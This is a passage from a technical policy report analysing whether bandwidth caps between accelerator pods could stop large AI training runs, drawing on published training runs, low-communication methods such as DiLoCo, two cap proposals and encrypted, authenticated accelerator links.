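|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-way tensor, 16 stages | 237 GB | 4.7 s | 12% | 10.4 s |
| 4-way tensor, 32 stages | 101 GB | 2.0 s | 48% | 9.6 s |
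| 2-way tensor, 64 stages | 34 GB | 0.7 s | 197% | 15.8 s |

The best of these divisions reduces the loss only from 68 to 54 percent. The loss stays high because spreading a fixed batch over so many accelerators leaves few sequences for each copy of the model. With four times as many sequences per copy, from a larger batch or a smaller cluster, the four-way division would be about 34 percent slower than the same run with NVLink. Accelerators with more memory would also help, since each could hold more of the model and the pipeline could be shorter.

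Losing NVLink would therefore make it significantly harder to train a dense model of this size (one that uses all its parameters for every token), although a determined owner could still do it. Losing only the governed scale-out network would matter much less, because a pod of 128 accelerators, the size in Scher and Thiergart's example, could hold one copy of Meta's model, and only the gradients would have to leave the pod.

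### Tests on slower networks

Losses in direct tests were larger than the Llama 3 estimate, mainly because the tests divided the work less favorably. In *TRANSIT*, Kim, Satchanov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters on H100s and cut each network card's bandwidth from 400 to 100 Gb/s. Training became 1.5 times slower with FSDP on 24 GPUs, and 2.4 times slower with FSDP and tensor parallelism together on 16 GPUs.

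If communication and computation did not overlap, communication would have taken about a sixth of the original step in the first case and almost half in the second, compared with 4 to 6 percent in Meta's run. Kim and colleagues' GPUs communicated more because each stored only a slice of the parameters and gradients, and had to collect a layer's full parameters from the other GPUs whenever it used that layer. Meta's accelerators kept the parameters after the forward pass so that they didn't have to collect them again.

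The gap between the two setups is probably large because they do different amounts of work with each layer they collect. With plain FSDP, the four GPUs in a server process four sequences each time they collect the parameters. With tensor parallelism, they share a single sequence, but the server has to collect nearly as much data. The tensor-parallel setup was reasonable for a small cluster, where it saves memory, but an owner with a slow network would avoid it.

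Kim and colleagues also tried using fewer GPUs and keeping part of the training data in the servers' ordinary memory. Eight GPUs with tensor parallelism and FSDP were only 1.5 times slower at 100 Gb/s than at 400 Gb/s. On the slower network, each GPU performed 161 trillion operations per second, compared with 112 trillion when the job ran on 16 GPUs. The 16 GPUs were still faster in total, but the result shows that an owner can use more memory to get by with less bandwidth.

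In another test, 64 GPUs in 16 servers trained Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model. When Kim and colleagues slowed the network cards of a single server to 100 Gb/s, the entire job ran at half speed. A replacement network therefore has to be fast enough at every server the job uses. An owner who replaced only 15 of 16 governed connections would gain little if the job still used the last one.

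*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer 2, a large cluster with a cheap network. It had 10,000 A100 GPUs of the PCIe type, which plug into ordinary server slots. DeepSeek designed it in 2021, mostly for models with fewer than a billion parameters. Eight GPUs shared one 200 Gb/s InfiniBand card, so each had 25 Gb/s, an eighth of the bandwidth per GPU in NVIDIA's standard A100 server. The network needed 122 switches, compared with 1,320 for a standard cluster of that size.

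NVIDIA's standard communication software, NCCL, worked badly on these servers, so DeepSeek wrote its own, called HFReduce. It copies the gradients from each server's eight GPUs into the server's main memory, adds them there and sends only the sum over the network. In tests with 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce reached 6.3 to 8.1 GB/s between servers, while NCCL reached 1.6 to 4.8 GB/s.

DeepSeek divided a Llama model with 13 billion parameters into four pipeline stages, so each GPU had about 6.5 GB of gradients. If all eight GPUs in a server sent their own gradients in a ring, the exchange would take an estimated four seconds at the rated speed. DeepSeek assigned the eight GPUs to different copies of the model, so if all eight held the same stage, the server could add up their gradients first and the exchange would take about half a second. Meta couldn't save bandwidth this way because each GPU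 in its servers held a different part of the model.

An and colleagues report a step time of 64.1 seconds on 64 GPUs and 9.7 seconds on 512. They give the scaling efficiency as 91 percent, but the step times imply 82 percent. Some of the loss is pipeline idle time, since each copy of the model had fewer sequences to process in the larger job. If the stated batch size of 4,096 counts sequences, each GPU performed about 131 trillion useful operations per second in the 512-GPU job. That is about 60 percent of the 220 trillion that these GPUs reached in DeepSeek's matrix multiplication benchmark, which doesn't use the network.

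This is strong evidence that a 13-billion-parameter model can train well at 25 Gb/s per GPU, but weaker evidence for models 30 times larger, which need many more pipeline stages or tensor parallelism. Fire-Flyer 2 also had some NVLink. When DeepSeek began training large language models, it added bridges that connected the GPUs in pairs at 600 GB/s so that they could use tensor parallelism. An and colleagues also report that the cluster reached 83 percent of the speed of NVIDIA's standard server, but that figure comes from the same benchmark, not a training run.

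DeepSeek's cluster layout is also relevant to limits on cluster size. To save money, DeepSeek built two networks, each with about 600 GPU servers, and joined them with a few links. Its scheduler allowed at most one job at a time to span both networks, and arranged that job so that only one pair of servers exchanged data between them. According to An and colleagues, a job could still use every server efficiently.

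### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models strain the network more because they do less computation for each token. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that training takes 250 billion operations per token, about a tenth as many as for Llama 3 405B. But every token has to travel to its experts and back in nearly every layer.

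DeepSeek distributed each layer's 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, with four experts on each GPU. A router picks eight experts for each token, and a ninth expert processes every token. Each token is represented by about 7,000 values, which the GPUs send out at one byte each and return at two bytes each. If a token goes to four other servers, one layer moves 84 KB. Over 61 layers, and assuming the same amount again for the backward pass, the total is about 10 MB per token.

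At the published training speed, each GPU processes about 30,700 tokens per 19.9-second step, so it would send about 315 GB per step for its experts' traffic alone.

| Traffic | Data per accelerator per step | Step time | Link speed needed to fit it into the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, gradients | 12.6 to 19 GB | 6.2 s | 16 to 24 Gb/s |
| Llama 3 405B, tensor parallelism | 237 GB | 6.2 s | 306 Gb/s |
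| DeepSeek-V3, experts | About 315 GB | 19.9 s | About 126 Gb/s |

Unlike Meta's tensor-parallel traffic, the experts' traffic crossed the scale-out network. At 100 Gb/s, this traffic would take 25 seconds per step, making each step at least a quarter longer even if communication overlapped perfectly with computation. At 25 Gb/s, a step would take about five times as long. The losses would probably be greater, since *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes computation and communication between servers as taking about equally long.

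DeepSeek hid most of this communication with a pipeline schedule called DualPipe. It feeds mini-batches into the pipeline from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. While the GPU computes part of one mini-batch, it sends and receives tokens for the other. This works as long as communication doesn't take longer than computation, so DualPipe probably couldn't hide all the communication on a much slower network.

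A larger scale-up network would remove most of the problem. DeepSeek's group of 64 GPUs spans eight servers but would fit inside one 72-GPU rack, where NVLink could carry the experts' traffic in less than a second per step. Only the gradients and the pipeline traffic would leave the rack. For this reason, *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) warns against comparing its results from eight-GPU servers with results from 72-GPU racks.

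NVLink groups are also still growing, and *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) mentions plans for groups of 1,152 GPUs. As they grow, more of the demanding traffic stays off the scale-out network, so training depends less on the switches where most proposals would place a limit.

### The H800 and DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is also a test of training with weaker NVLink. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. To comply with the US export rule of October 2022, NVIDIA reduced the H800's NVLink bandwidth from 900 to 400 GB/s, or 200 GB/s in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160. The H800 was also slower at high-precision arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but hardly for AI training. Each GPU still had a full 400 Gb/s network card.

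By the estimate for Llama 3, this reduction would have made each step of Meta's run only about 11 percent longer, because the tensor-parallel traffic would have taken 1.2 seconds instead of 0.5.

DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. It used 16 pipeline stages, distributed the experts across servers, and saved memory by recomputing some intermediate results instead of storing them. It also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. A token crosses InfiniBand once for each of those servers, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs inside. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight different servers, and InfiniBand would have to carry up to twice as much data.

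These methods used up to 20 of each GPU's 132 processing units for communication instead of training computation. DeepSeek's engineers also had to write their own communication programs, and they recommend that future hardware take over this work.

DeepSeek-V3 still reached a model FLOP utilization of 43.7 percent, or 38.9 percent by a stricter way of counting. Meta reached a similar 41 percent on unrestricted H100s, but comparing these figures overstates DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the chip's speed, while the percentages are relative to the 16-bit peak. Nobody has published a run of the same model on H100s, so it is unknown exactly how much the weaker NVLink slowed training, but it didn't prevent DeepSeek from training one of the best open models of its time.

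The number of chips may have been the tighter constraint. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 GPUs with two layers of switches, but *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that policy and regulatory constraints kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

### Why the export rule dropped its bandwidth threshold

The October 2022 rule restricted a data-center chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both computing speed and the total rate at which it could exchange data with other chips. The data-rate threshold was 600 GB/s, counting both directions. A chip below that rate didn't need a license under this part of the rule, however fast it computed. NVIDIA could therefore sell the H800 in China with the H100's full speed in the arithmetic that AI training uses.

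The Commerce Department removed the bandwidth test in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. The law firm Baker McKenzie describes the change as a response to workarounds. Since then, either a chip's computing performance or its performance density, which relates performance to chip size, can be enough to make it subject to the rule. The Bureau added the density test to preempt further workarounds.

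DeepSeek-V3 supports the reasoning behind that decision, though it came out more than a year later and can't have influenced it. A chip maker could meet the threshold by cutting NVLink bandwidth by a little over half, and a capable developer could make up for most of the loss with software.

This history is only limited evidence about caps on cluster size, because the 2022 threshold left the H800 with 400 GB/s of NVLink and did not restrict the network between servers. The fixed-pod proposal that followed the 2023 request for comments would allow less than 1 GB/s outside the pod. In the estimate for Llama 3, an accelerator limited to 1 GB/s (8 Gb/s) would need at least 12.6 seconds to exchange its gradients, twice the length of Meta's original training step.

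## How slow must the links be before a large training run becomes impractical?

The links have to be much slower than ordinary office networking. If each pod of 128 accelerators shared a 10 Gb/s connection to the other pods, standard data parallelism would train a model the size of Llama 3 405B about 100 times more slowly. But newer methods, which exchange updates rarely and in compressed form, might train the same model at nearly full speed over 100 Mb/s. Slowing these methods 100-fold would require a cap of about 1 Mb/s for the whole pod. A looser cap is enough only if the model is too large to fit in one pod.

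The slowdown needed to make a large training run impractical depends on who owns the cluster. At a tenth of its normal speed, a 90-day run would take two and a half years, which a government might accept for an important enough model. At a hundredth, it would take almost 25 years, and the accelerators would be obsolete long before it finished. Scher and Thiergart aim for the hundredfold slowdown.

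### What a pod sends and receives

The proposed cap relies on the difference in traffic between a pod that trains a model and a pod that answers requests. The calculation uses Llama 3 405B because Meta documented its training in detail, and a pod of 128 H100s because Meta used that many for each copy of the model.

In a simple version of training across pods, each pod sends its gradients to a central server, which adds up all the pods' gradients and sends back the total. At two bytes for each of 405 billion parameters, each pod sends and receives about 810 GB per step. Meta's steps took 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs 131 GB/s each way to keep its full speed. That is about 8 Gb/s per accelerator, half of what the exchange would need if the pods passed gradients around a ring.

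A pod that answers requests mostly receives and returns text. In Meta's tests, 16 GPUs read about 5,000 tokens of input per second, so 128 GPUs would read about 40,000. The model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so each token can be identified with 17 bits, and the pod would receive 85 KB/s. Writing text is slower than reading it, so the pod would send only about 17 KB/s. As a check, Scher and Thiergart also calculated that a pod reads 45 KB/s of text during training.

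Gradients therefore need about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as requests, so a bandwidth cap could block training while still allowing requests. The cap would have to be lower than the bandwidth gradients need here, though, because developers can reduce training traffic. Scher and Thiergart allow for the possibility that pods exchange updates 100 times less often and that each update is 100 times smaller. A pod would then send 8.1 GB every 620 seconds, or 13.1 MB/s.

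They set the cap at about a hundredth of that rate, 125 KB/s (1 Mb/s) in each direction. This gives a pod almost 50 percent more bandwidth than it needs for text. Ethernet links usually run at 1 Gb/s or more, at least 1,000 times the cap.

The table applies the same figures to other link speeds and shows how many times longer training would take if communication overlapped perfectly with computation.

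| Connection for the whole 128-accelerator pod | Standard data parallelism | Exchanges 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Tb/s | 1.05 | No slowdown |
| 10 Gb/s | 105 | No slowdown |
| 1 Gb/s (ordinary Ethernet) | 1,050 | No slowdown |
| 100 Mb/s | 10,500 | 1.05 |
| 10 Mb/s | 105,000 | 10.5 |
| 1 Mb/s (the proposed cap) | About 1 million | 105 |

An inspector who replaced a pod's fast network with a single ordinary Ethernet cable would stop standard training. But if the two reductions work at this scale, the cable would have more than nine times the capacity training would then need.

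Pods could also split the model by layers (pipeline parallelism) and send activations instead of gradients. This narrows the gap, since the activations for one token in Llama 3 take about 15,000 times as many bits as the token. Scher and Thiergart consider a model with unusually narrow layers, in which each token has 5,000 two-byte values. A 1 Mb/s connection could carry 12.5 such tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, the pods would process 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than Meta's cluster.

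The cap is too low for one legitimate purpose, loading a large model onto a pod. At 1 Mb/s, loading Llama 3 405B would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection for short periods, perhaps once every 48 hours. They present the whole calculation as an illustration and describe the allowance for better training methods as a large source of error.

### How low-communication training works

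In standard data parallelism, the copies of the model exchange gradients after every step and so remain identical. DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets the copies drift apart for a while. It works as follows:

1. Each group of accelerators starts with the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Each group trains alone on its own share of the text for *H* steps, often between 20 and 500, and ends with slightly different parameters, *θₘ*.
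3. Each group calculates the difference *θ* − *θₘ*, called a pseudo-gradient. It records how far the group's training has moved each parameter.
4. The groups average their pseudo-gradients and use the average to update *θ*. They all continue from the new value.

A pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, so exchanging one every *H* steps reduces total traffic by a factor of *H*. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives a factor of 500 for the methods that communicate least. However, groups that train alone for long may move in different directions, which makes their average less useful. Developers partly correct for this in the fourth step by applying the average with momentum, which gives more weight to movements that the groups repeat from one round to the next.

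The first version of DiLoCo still needed a fast link when all groups exchanged their updates. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times while training continues. This lowers the peak speed the link must support.

Other methods, called *communication-efficient* variants, make each update smaller and differ in what they leave out. SparseLoCo, the one used in the largest run so far, divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends only the 64 largest values in each block. Each of these takes 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, a 146-fold reduction. The group records what it left out and adds it to the next update, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*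 (2025) reports that participants in a reward scheme had used SparseLoCo over the internet for models with 8 billion and 72 billion parameters.

### The largest runs and their quality

Scher and Thiergart had little evidence for their allowance when they wrote in November 2024. DiLoCo had matched standard training with 500 steps between exchanges, but only on a model with 150 million parameters. In a follow-up on a model with 1.1 billion parameters, quality was slightly worse with 125 steps and fell further with 500. The hundredfold compression came from fine-tuning, which changes a finished model much less than training from scratch does. Multiplying the two reductions therefore gave only a rough guess.

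Much larger runs have followed. The table lists the best documented.

| Run | Parameters | Training text | Groups | Steps between exchanges | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 | 100 | Below Llama 2 7B |
| Consilience, first run | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Not given | 1, with compression | Below INTELLECT-1 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | 141 billion tokens | 8 | 24 | Same as standard training |
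| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Up to 20 | 30 | Similar to Llama 2 70B |

INTELLECT-1 was trained on up to 112 H100 GPUs on several continents. Groups of these GPUs computed for about 38 minutes, then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so the GPUs were busy 82 percent of the time. The model scored 32.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta trained on twice as much text in an ordinary cluster, scored 41.7 percent. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that models trained over the internet did worse than others of their size, but thought this might reflect the developers' priorities more than a limit of the method.

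Covenant-72B gave better results. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how groups with at least eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs each trained the model over the internet. Anyone with the hardware could join, and on average about 17 groups contributed to each exchange of updates. The stated connection speeds were no more than 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. The groups computed for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates for 70 seconds, so the accelerators were busy 94.5 percent of the time.

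These speeds are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. At 146-fold compression, an update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which takes 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s. Each group also has to download the others' updates, and downloading 19 updates at 500 Mb/s would take ten minutes. Some groups may have had faster connections than the stated limits. But even with the longer times, the accelerators would have been busy about 60 percent of the time, so slow links would not have stopped the run.

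On MMLU, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 for Llama 2 70B and 65.5 for LLM360's 65-billion-parameter K2, which were both trained in ordinary clusters on more text. Covenant-72B was a few points behind on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 for Llama 2 and 82.9 for K2. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to training data. That seems plausible, but better data could also have hidden a loss from the slow links. Nobody trained the same model in an ordinary cluster for comparison. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so matching it is a modest achievement by 2026 standards.

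*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, 2026) reports a controlled comparison in which a model with 5 billion parameters was trained on a trillion tokens, once in the standard way and once in eight groups that exchanged updates through a central program. The standard model averaged 70.1 percent on text tests and 58.7 percent on image tests, while the model trained in groups averaged 69.8 and 58.8 percent. Training in groups needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Dense models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and two mixture-of-experts models also performed about as well when trained this way as with standard training.

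In this version, if one group falls behind or fails, the others continue, and the central program combines whatever updates have arrived. The groups can also use different generations of chips. Douillard and colleagues developed this version mainly to keep very large clusters running through hardware failures, so companies have reasons to improve these methods other than avoiding a cap.

All of these runs were much smaller than those used to train the largest models. At six operations per parameter per token, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/80 of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Meta used for Llama 3 405B. No one has published a test of whether quality holds up at 80 times the scale with hundreds of groups instead of 20. Larger models lost less from the method in Google's tests, which is encouraging.

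Covenant-72B reduced the data sent by less than the 10,000-fold that Scher and Thiergart allowed for. Each of its groups sent about 2,200 times less data than it would have by sending two-byte gradients after every step. With the same methods, a pod training Llama 3 405B would need to send about 480 Mb/s, rather than the 105 Mb/s they allowed for, and the proposed cap would slow training almost 500-fold. An ordinary 1 Gb/s link would still be fast enough for sending updates, though the downloads would be larger unless a central server combined the updates.

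*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) models large runs spread across many small groups with slow connections. It concludes that rules based on cluster size need support from other measures, such as chip tracking and limits on memory.

Low-communication training changes only how the accelerators in a run have to be connected, which is the one thing a switch-level limit controls. It doesn't reduce the number of accelerators needed, so Kryś and colleagues expect the companies with the most chips to stay ahead.

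### Room for a full copy of the model

A regulator can use the memory requirement of DiLoCo and its successors. Each group trains alone between exchanges, so it must hold a full copy of the model and its training state. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the usual total at 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its gradient, a more precise copy and the optimizer's records. Inference needs only one or two bytes per parameter, so a pod just large enough to run a model is much too small to train it.

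The memory of a pod determines the largest model it can train without sending activations to other pods:

| Pod | Accelerator memory | Largest model at 16 bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 40 billion parameters |
| 128 H100s | 10.2 TB | 640 billion |
| One rack of 72 GB200 GPUs | 13.5 TB | 840 billion |

These figures leave no room for activations, so the real limits are somewhat lower. Developers can raise them by using fewer bytes per parameter or, as Covenant-72B did, by moving part of the data to the servers' ordinary memory.

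Marin 535B, a model whose developers are publishing the whole training process, needs 8.6 TB, so a single 72-GPU rack could hold a full copy. A model of this size would therefore still be suitable for low-communication training if a regulator made every rack a pod. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters and a plan to train it for about three months on 18 trillion tokens. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 of these racks and will take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

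Smaller pods would lower the limit but make large models slower and more expensive to serve. Scher and Thiergart chose 128 accelerators partly because inference is more efficient in larger groups, even though about ten could hold some of the best models at the time.

Some methods split the model's layers among groups connected by slow links, so that no group needs a full copy of the model, but these methods are less developed. One of them, SWARM, has trained a model with about a billion parameters over 500 Mb/s links, which are much faster than the proposed cap would allow. Work on reducing this traffic continues, for example in *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026). If such compression worked for large models, pod memory would matter less.

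### A test on four GPUs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used a prototype, published in July 2026, to measure the difference between training and inference on real equipment. It had two servers, each with two A100 GPUs, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. For training, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model, with the parameters divided among all four GPUs. For inference, they generated text with Llama 2 70B, and images and short videos with other models. In a final test, they trained Llama 3.1 with DiLoCo, and the servers exchanged updates only every 500 steps.

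| Job | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| DiLoCo | Almost none between exchanges, then 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Text generation | About 10 KB/s on average |
| Image generation | Up to about 700 KB/s |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with long pauses |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a threshold of 1 MB/s, or 8 Mb/s. All the inference jobs stayed below it once the models had loaded. DiLoCo reduced the total traffic from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but its exchanges still reached at least 150 times the threshold, and the monitor raised an alert.

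They also concluded that a hard cap of 1 MB/s would prevent the training jobs from finishing in a reasonable time. This is right for the jobs they ran, because an uncompressed update for 8 billion parameters is about 16 GB and would take more than four hours to send. But their DiLoCo test used no heavy compression. At the compression ratio Covenant-72B achieved, the same update would be about 220 MB and take less than four minutes. An update for Llama 3 405B, compressed by the same ratio, would be about 11 GB and take three hours, while the computing between exchanges would take ten minutes if they were 100 steps apart. The cap would therefore slow a large run considerably, but it might have little effect on a small one.

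The amount of bandwidth inference needs is also uncertain. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a 72-GPU rack running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, would need 1.4 MB/s for text alone, which exceeds their threshold. Image generation on four GPUs came close to the threshold. A busy rack would need a higher cap, but raising the cap also helps training.

They acknowledge other limits of the test. The GPUs had no NVLink, the models were small, and the software lacked optimizations that companies use in production. The jobs also left out experimental work, which takes up much of the computing at AI companies and may produce different network traffic. They consider the basic idea sound, and one of their next steps is to look for realistic worst cases in both training and inference.

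### Lucid Computing's looser cap

Lucid Computing's design, published in August 2026, has a much higher cap of 1 Gb/s for each 72-GPU pod. It is meant to prevent the training of models much larger than the 6 trillion parameters that a pod can serve. The company estimates that Anthropic's Fable is that size, and its main example of a larger model has 60 trillion parameters.

Such a model doesn't fit in a pod. Training it takes 480 TB of memory even at 8 bytes per parameter, half the usual amount. A rack has 30.5 TB of GPU and CPU memory combined, so one copy needs 16 racks. The GPUs in those racks would have to pass activations through the capped connections for every token, and exchanging updates less often wouldn't reduce this traffic.

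The company's lowest estimate of the slowdown comes from a few steps:

1. Without a cap, each rack could process its share of the training at 12,000 tokens per second.
2. A token passes through 16 racks and its gradient comes back through the same racks, which makes 30 transfers between racks.
3. Each transfer is about 32 KB, or 8 KB with fourfold compression. All 30 add up to about 246 KB per token.
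4. At 125 MB/s, a rack can send and receive enough for only about 500 tokens per second, so the cap slows training about 24 times.
5. Random routing multiplies this by about 16, for a slowdown of roughly 370 times.

The last step depends on the design's random router because pods can't send data to each other directly. In pipeline training, only racks with the next group of layers can use a rack's output. If one rack in 16 has those layers, 15 of 16 messages go to the wrong racks and use up bandwidth there.

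Lucid Computing estimates a slowdown of at least about 350 times, after rounding down, and considers 1,000 to 10,000 times more likely. In its example, a training run that would normally occupy 440 racks for three months would take about four years on 10,000 racks with 720,000 GPUs. Two further improvements, stronger compression and an unusually narrow model, could reduce the slowdown to about 140 times, but nobody has demonstrated them.

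The result follows from the stated assumptions, but the design is untested, and an AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude produced the appendix with these calculations. Most of the assumptions, such as perfect overlap and no idle time, favor the owner. The estimate is therefore conservative for existing training methods, but it can't account for future ones.

The random router supplies most of the protection. Without it, the slowdown would be a factor of about 24, which a determined government might accept. The company recommends that auditors assign pods to routers at random and change the assignments periodically. Auditors would also have to check the memory and storage in each pod, since more memory means fewer transfers. The rate of the cap matters just as much, because at 10 Gb/s the slowdown would be a tenth as large.

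The estimated slowdown also falls quickly for smaller models. A copy of a model with 12 trillion parameters, twice the size the pods are meant to serve, would fit in four racks. The same formula then gives a slowdown of about 75 times, if the layer width and the share of parameters used for each token stay the same.

### Why the two caps differ a thousandfold

Part of the difference between 1 Mb/s and 1 Gb/s comes from how much traffic each proposal allows for inference.

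| Assumptions about inference | Data into the pod |
|---|---|
| 128 H100s, text only, 17 bits per token | 85 KB/s |
| 72 GB200 GPUs, text only, 4 bytes per token | 1.8 MB/s |
| The same, with encryption and message formatting | 5 to 6 MB/s |
| The same, with many images in the requests | 30 to 60 MB/s |

Scher and Thiergart set their cap slightly above the figure in the first row, while Lucid Computing set its cap at roughly twice the figure in the last row. Lucid's racks process 11 times as many tokens as the older pods because the GPUs are faster and Lucid assumes they run at half their peak speed. The largest remaining difference comes from images, which Scher and Thiergart would restrict or send to pods with additional oversight.

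Lucid Computing's cap can be higher because the proposals try to stop different kinds of training. Scher and Thiergart assume that each pod can hold the whole model and that only updates have to cross the connection. Low-communication methods reduce this traffic, so the cap has to be very low. Lucid Computing assumes that the model doesn't fit in one pod, so the owner has to send far more data between pods.

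For a model that does fit, the choice of cap matters a lot. Compressed as in Covenant-72B, an update for a model the size of Marin 535B would be about 15 GB. Sending it would take about two minutes at 1 Gb/s and 32 hours at 1 Mb/s. The 1 Gb/s cap would barely slow a training run that exchanged updates every hour or so, at least while few groups took part.

Neither cap is a safe default. The stricter one would restrict legitimate use on current equipment, since a rack running DeepSeek-R1 may need 11 times that bandwidth for text. The looser one would permit training models that were among the largest in the world in 2025. A regulator could choose a value between them, perhaps 20 to 50 Mb/s, for racks that handle only text, but would have to recalculate it as chips, models and training methods changed.

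Both proposals also assume that the capped connection is the only way out of the pod. A single undeclared 1 Gb/s cable would give a pod 1,000 times the bandwidth that Scher and Thiergart allow, so both caps depend on inspections that can rule out such links.

### Small models and reinforcement learning

A bandwidth cap has no effect on training that stays inside one pod. Based on the figures for Marin 535B, a 72-GPU rack can perform about 10²⁴ operations in a year, which is twice the computation used to train Covenant-72B but only about a 40th of that used for Llama 3 405B. An owner with many pods could also train a different model in each. Whether this matters depends on how capable such models are, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the computation needed to reach a dangerous level may fall as algorithms improve.

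Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because it has become an important part of developing large models. A model produces many answers to a set of problems, a program or another model grades them, and an update makes the better answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into producing the answers, which is inference. Pods that do this work send out text, as they would when serving customers, and occasionally receive new parameters. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore doubt that the contrast between training and inference holds here, and Kryś and colleagues describe this stage as particularly well suited to slow links.

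A cap would still limit how often the pods received new parameters. Sending a full set for Llama 3 405B would take almost two hours at 1 Gb/s and 75 days at 1 Mb/s. But developers could send much smaller updates by using LoRA, a technique in which they train a small number of additional parameters and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

Training on synthetic data has a similar effect. If developers spend most of their computing on using one model to write training text for another, most of the work is again inference. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their cap might not slow such a project much. Lucid Computing excludes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning within one pod from its estimate and would leave them to a later system in which inspectors rerun samples of the work. Neither proposal includes an estimate of how much its cap would slow reinforcement learning across many pods.

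## What would tie accelerators to the governed network?

A limit in the network would hold against replacement equipment if the accelerator, or a part it can't work without, exchanged data at high speed only with approved devices. An owner could then install any switch, but it would only carry encrypted data that unapproved devices couldn't read. NVIDIA's newest accelerators already encrypt their fastest links. But that encryption is meant to protect customers' data, owners can leave it off, and no outside body decides which accelerators get the keys.

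### How an accelerator can refuse traffic

Refusing unapproved devices takes both encryption and authentication. Encryption makes outgoing data unreadable without the right key. Authentication lets the receiver check who sent the data and reject it if the source isn't approved.

AES-GCM, a common method for fast links, does both. The sender encrypts the data by combining it with random-looking bits generated from a secret key, then attaches a tag calculated from the key and the encrypted data. The receiver calculates its own tag and rejects the data if the two differ. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends also count messages, so old traffic that is recorded and resent fails the check.

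A cap on cluster size depends mostly on authentication. In an all-reduce, every accelerator needs the others' gradients. If governed accelerators reject everything from outside their approved group, two groups can't combine their gradients, even if someone can read the traffic of both. Encryption also stops approved accelerators from sending usable data to older chips that accept traffic from any source.

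*Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees also describes a less demanding version for devices that can't process all their traffic this way. The sender leaves the data unencrypted, and the receiver authenticates only a random sample of it. If the receiver checks one block in a thousand, the chance that 10,000 forged blocks all escape detection is about one in 22,000. One gradient exchange in Meta's Llama 3 run would have filled about three million packets of 4 KB per accelerator, so even sparse checks would catch ordinary training traffic. Petrie and Aarne still prefer full encryption, because partial checks make it much harder to establish how secure the system is.

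### Forming a cluster with approved keys

Petrie and Aarne's full design gives each accelerator, or small group of accelerators, a guarantee processor. This is a small chip, simple enough for outsiders to audit, that checks whether the accelerator follows agreed rules. Before a job starts, the guarantee processors form an encrypted cluster as follows:

1. The owner declares a network graph, which lists every device by its unique identity and shows which devices may send data to which others.
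2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices to which it has to send data.
3. It asks an outside authority for permission. The authority returns an approval certificate and the public keys of the approved devices, and it can add limits on bandwidth or time. In a decentralized version, the processor instead looks up the public keys in a table stored on the device.
4. Each processor generates a random session key and loads it into the circuit that encrypts outgoing data.
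5. It encrypts the session key with the public key of each approved recipient and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key. They can also check that the sender has approval to communicate with them.
7. They load the session key into the circuit that decrypts incoming data, and training traffic can start.

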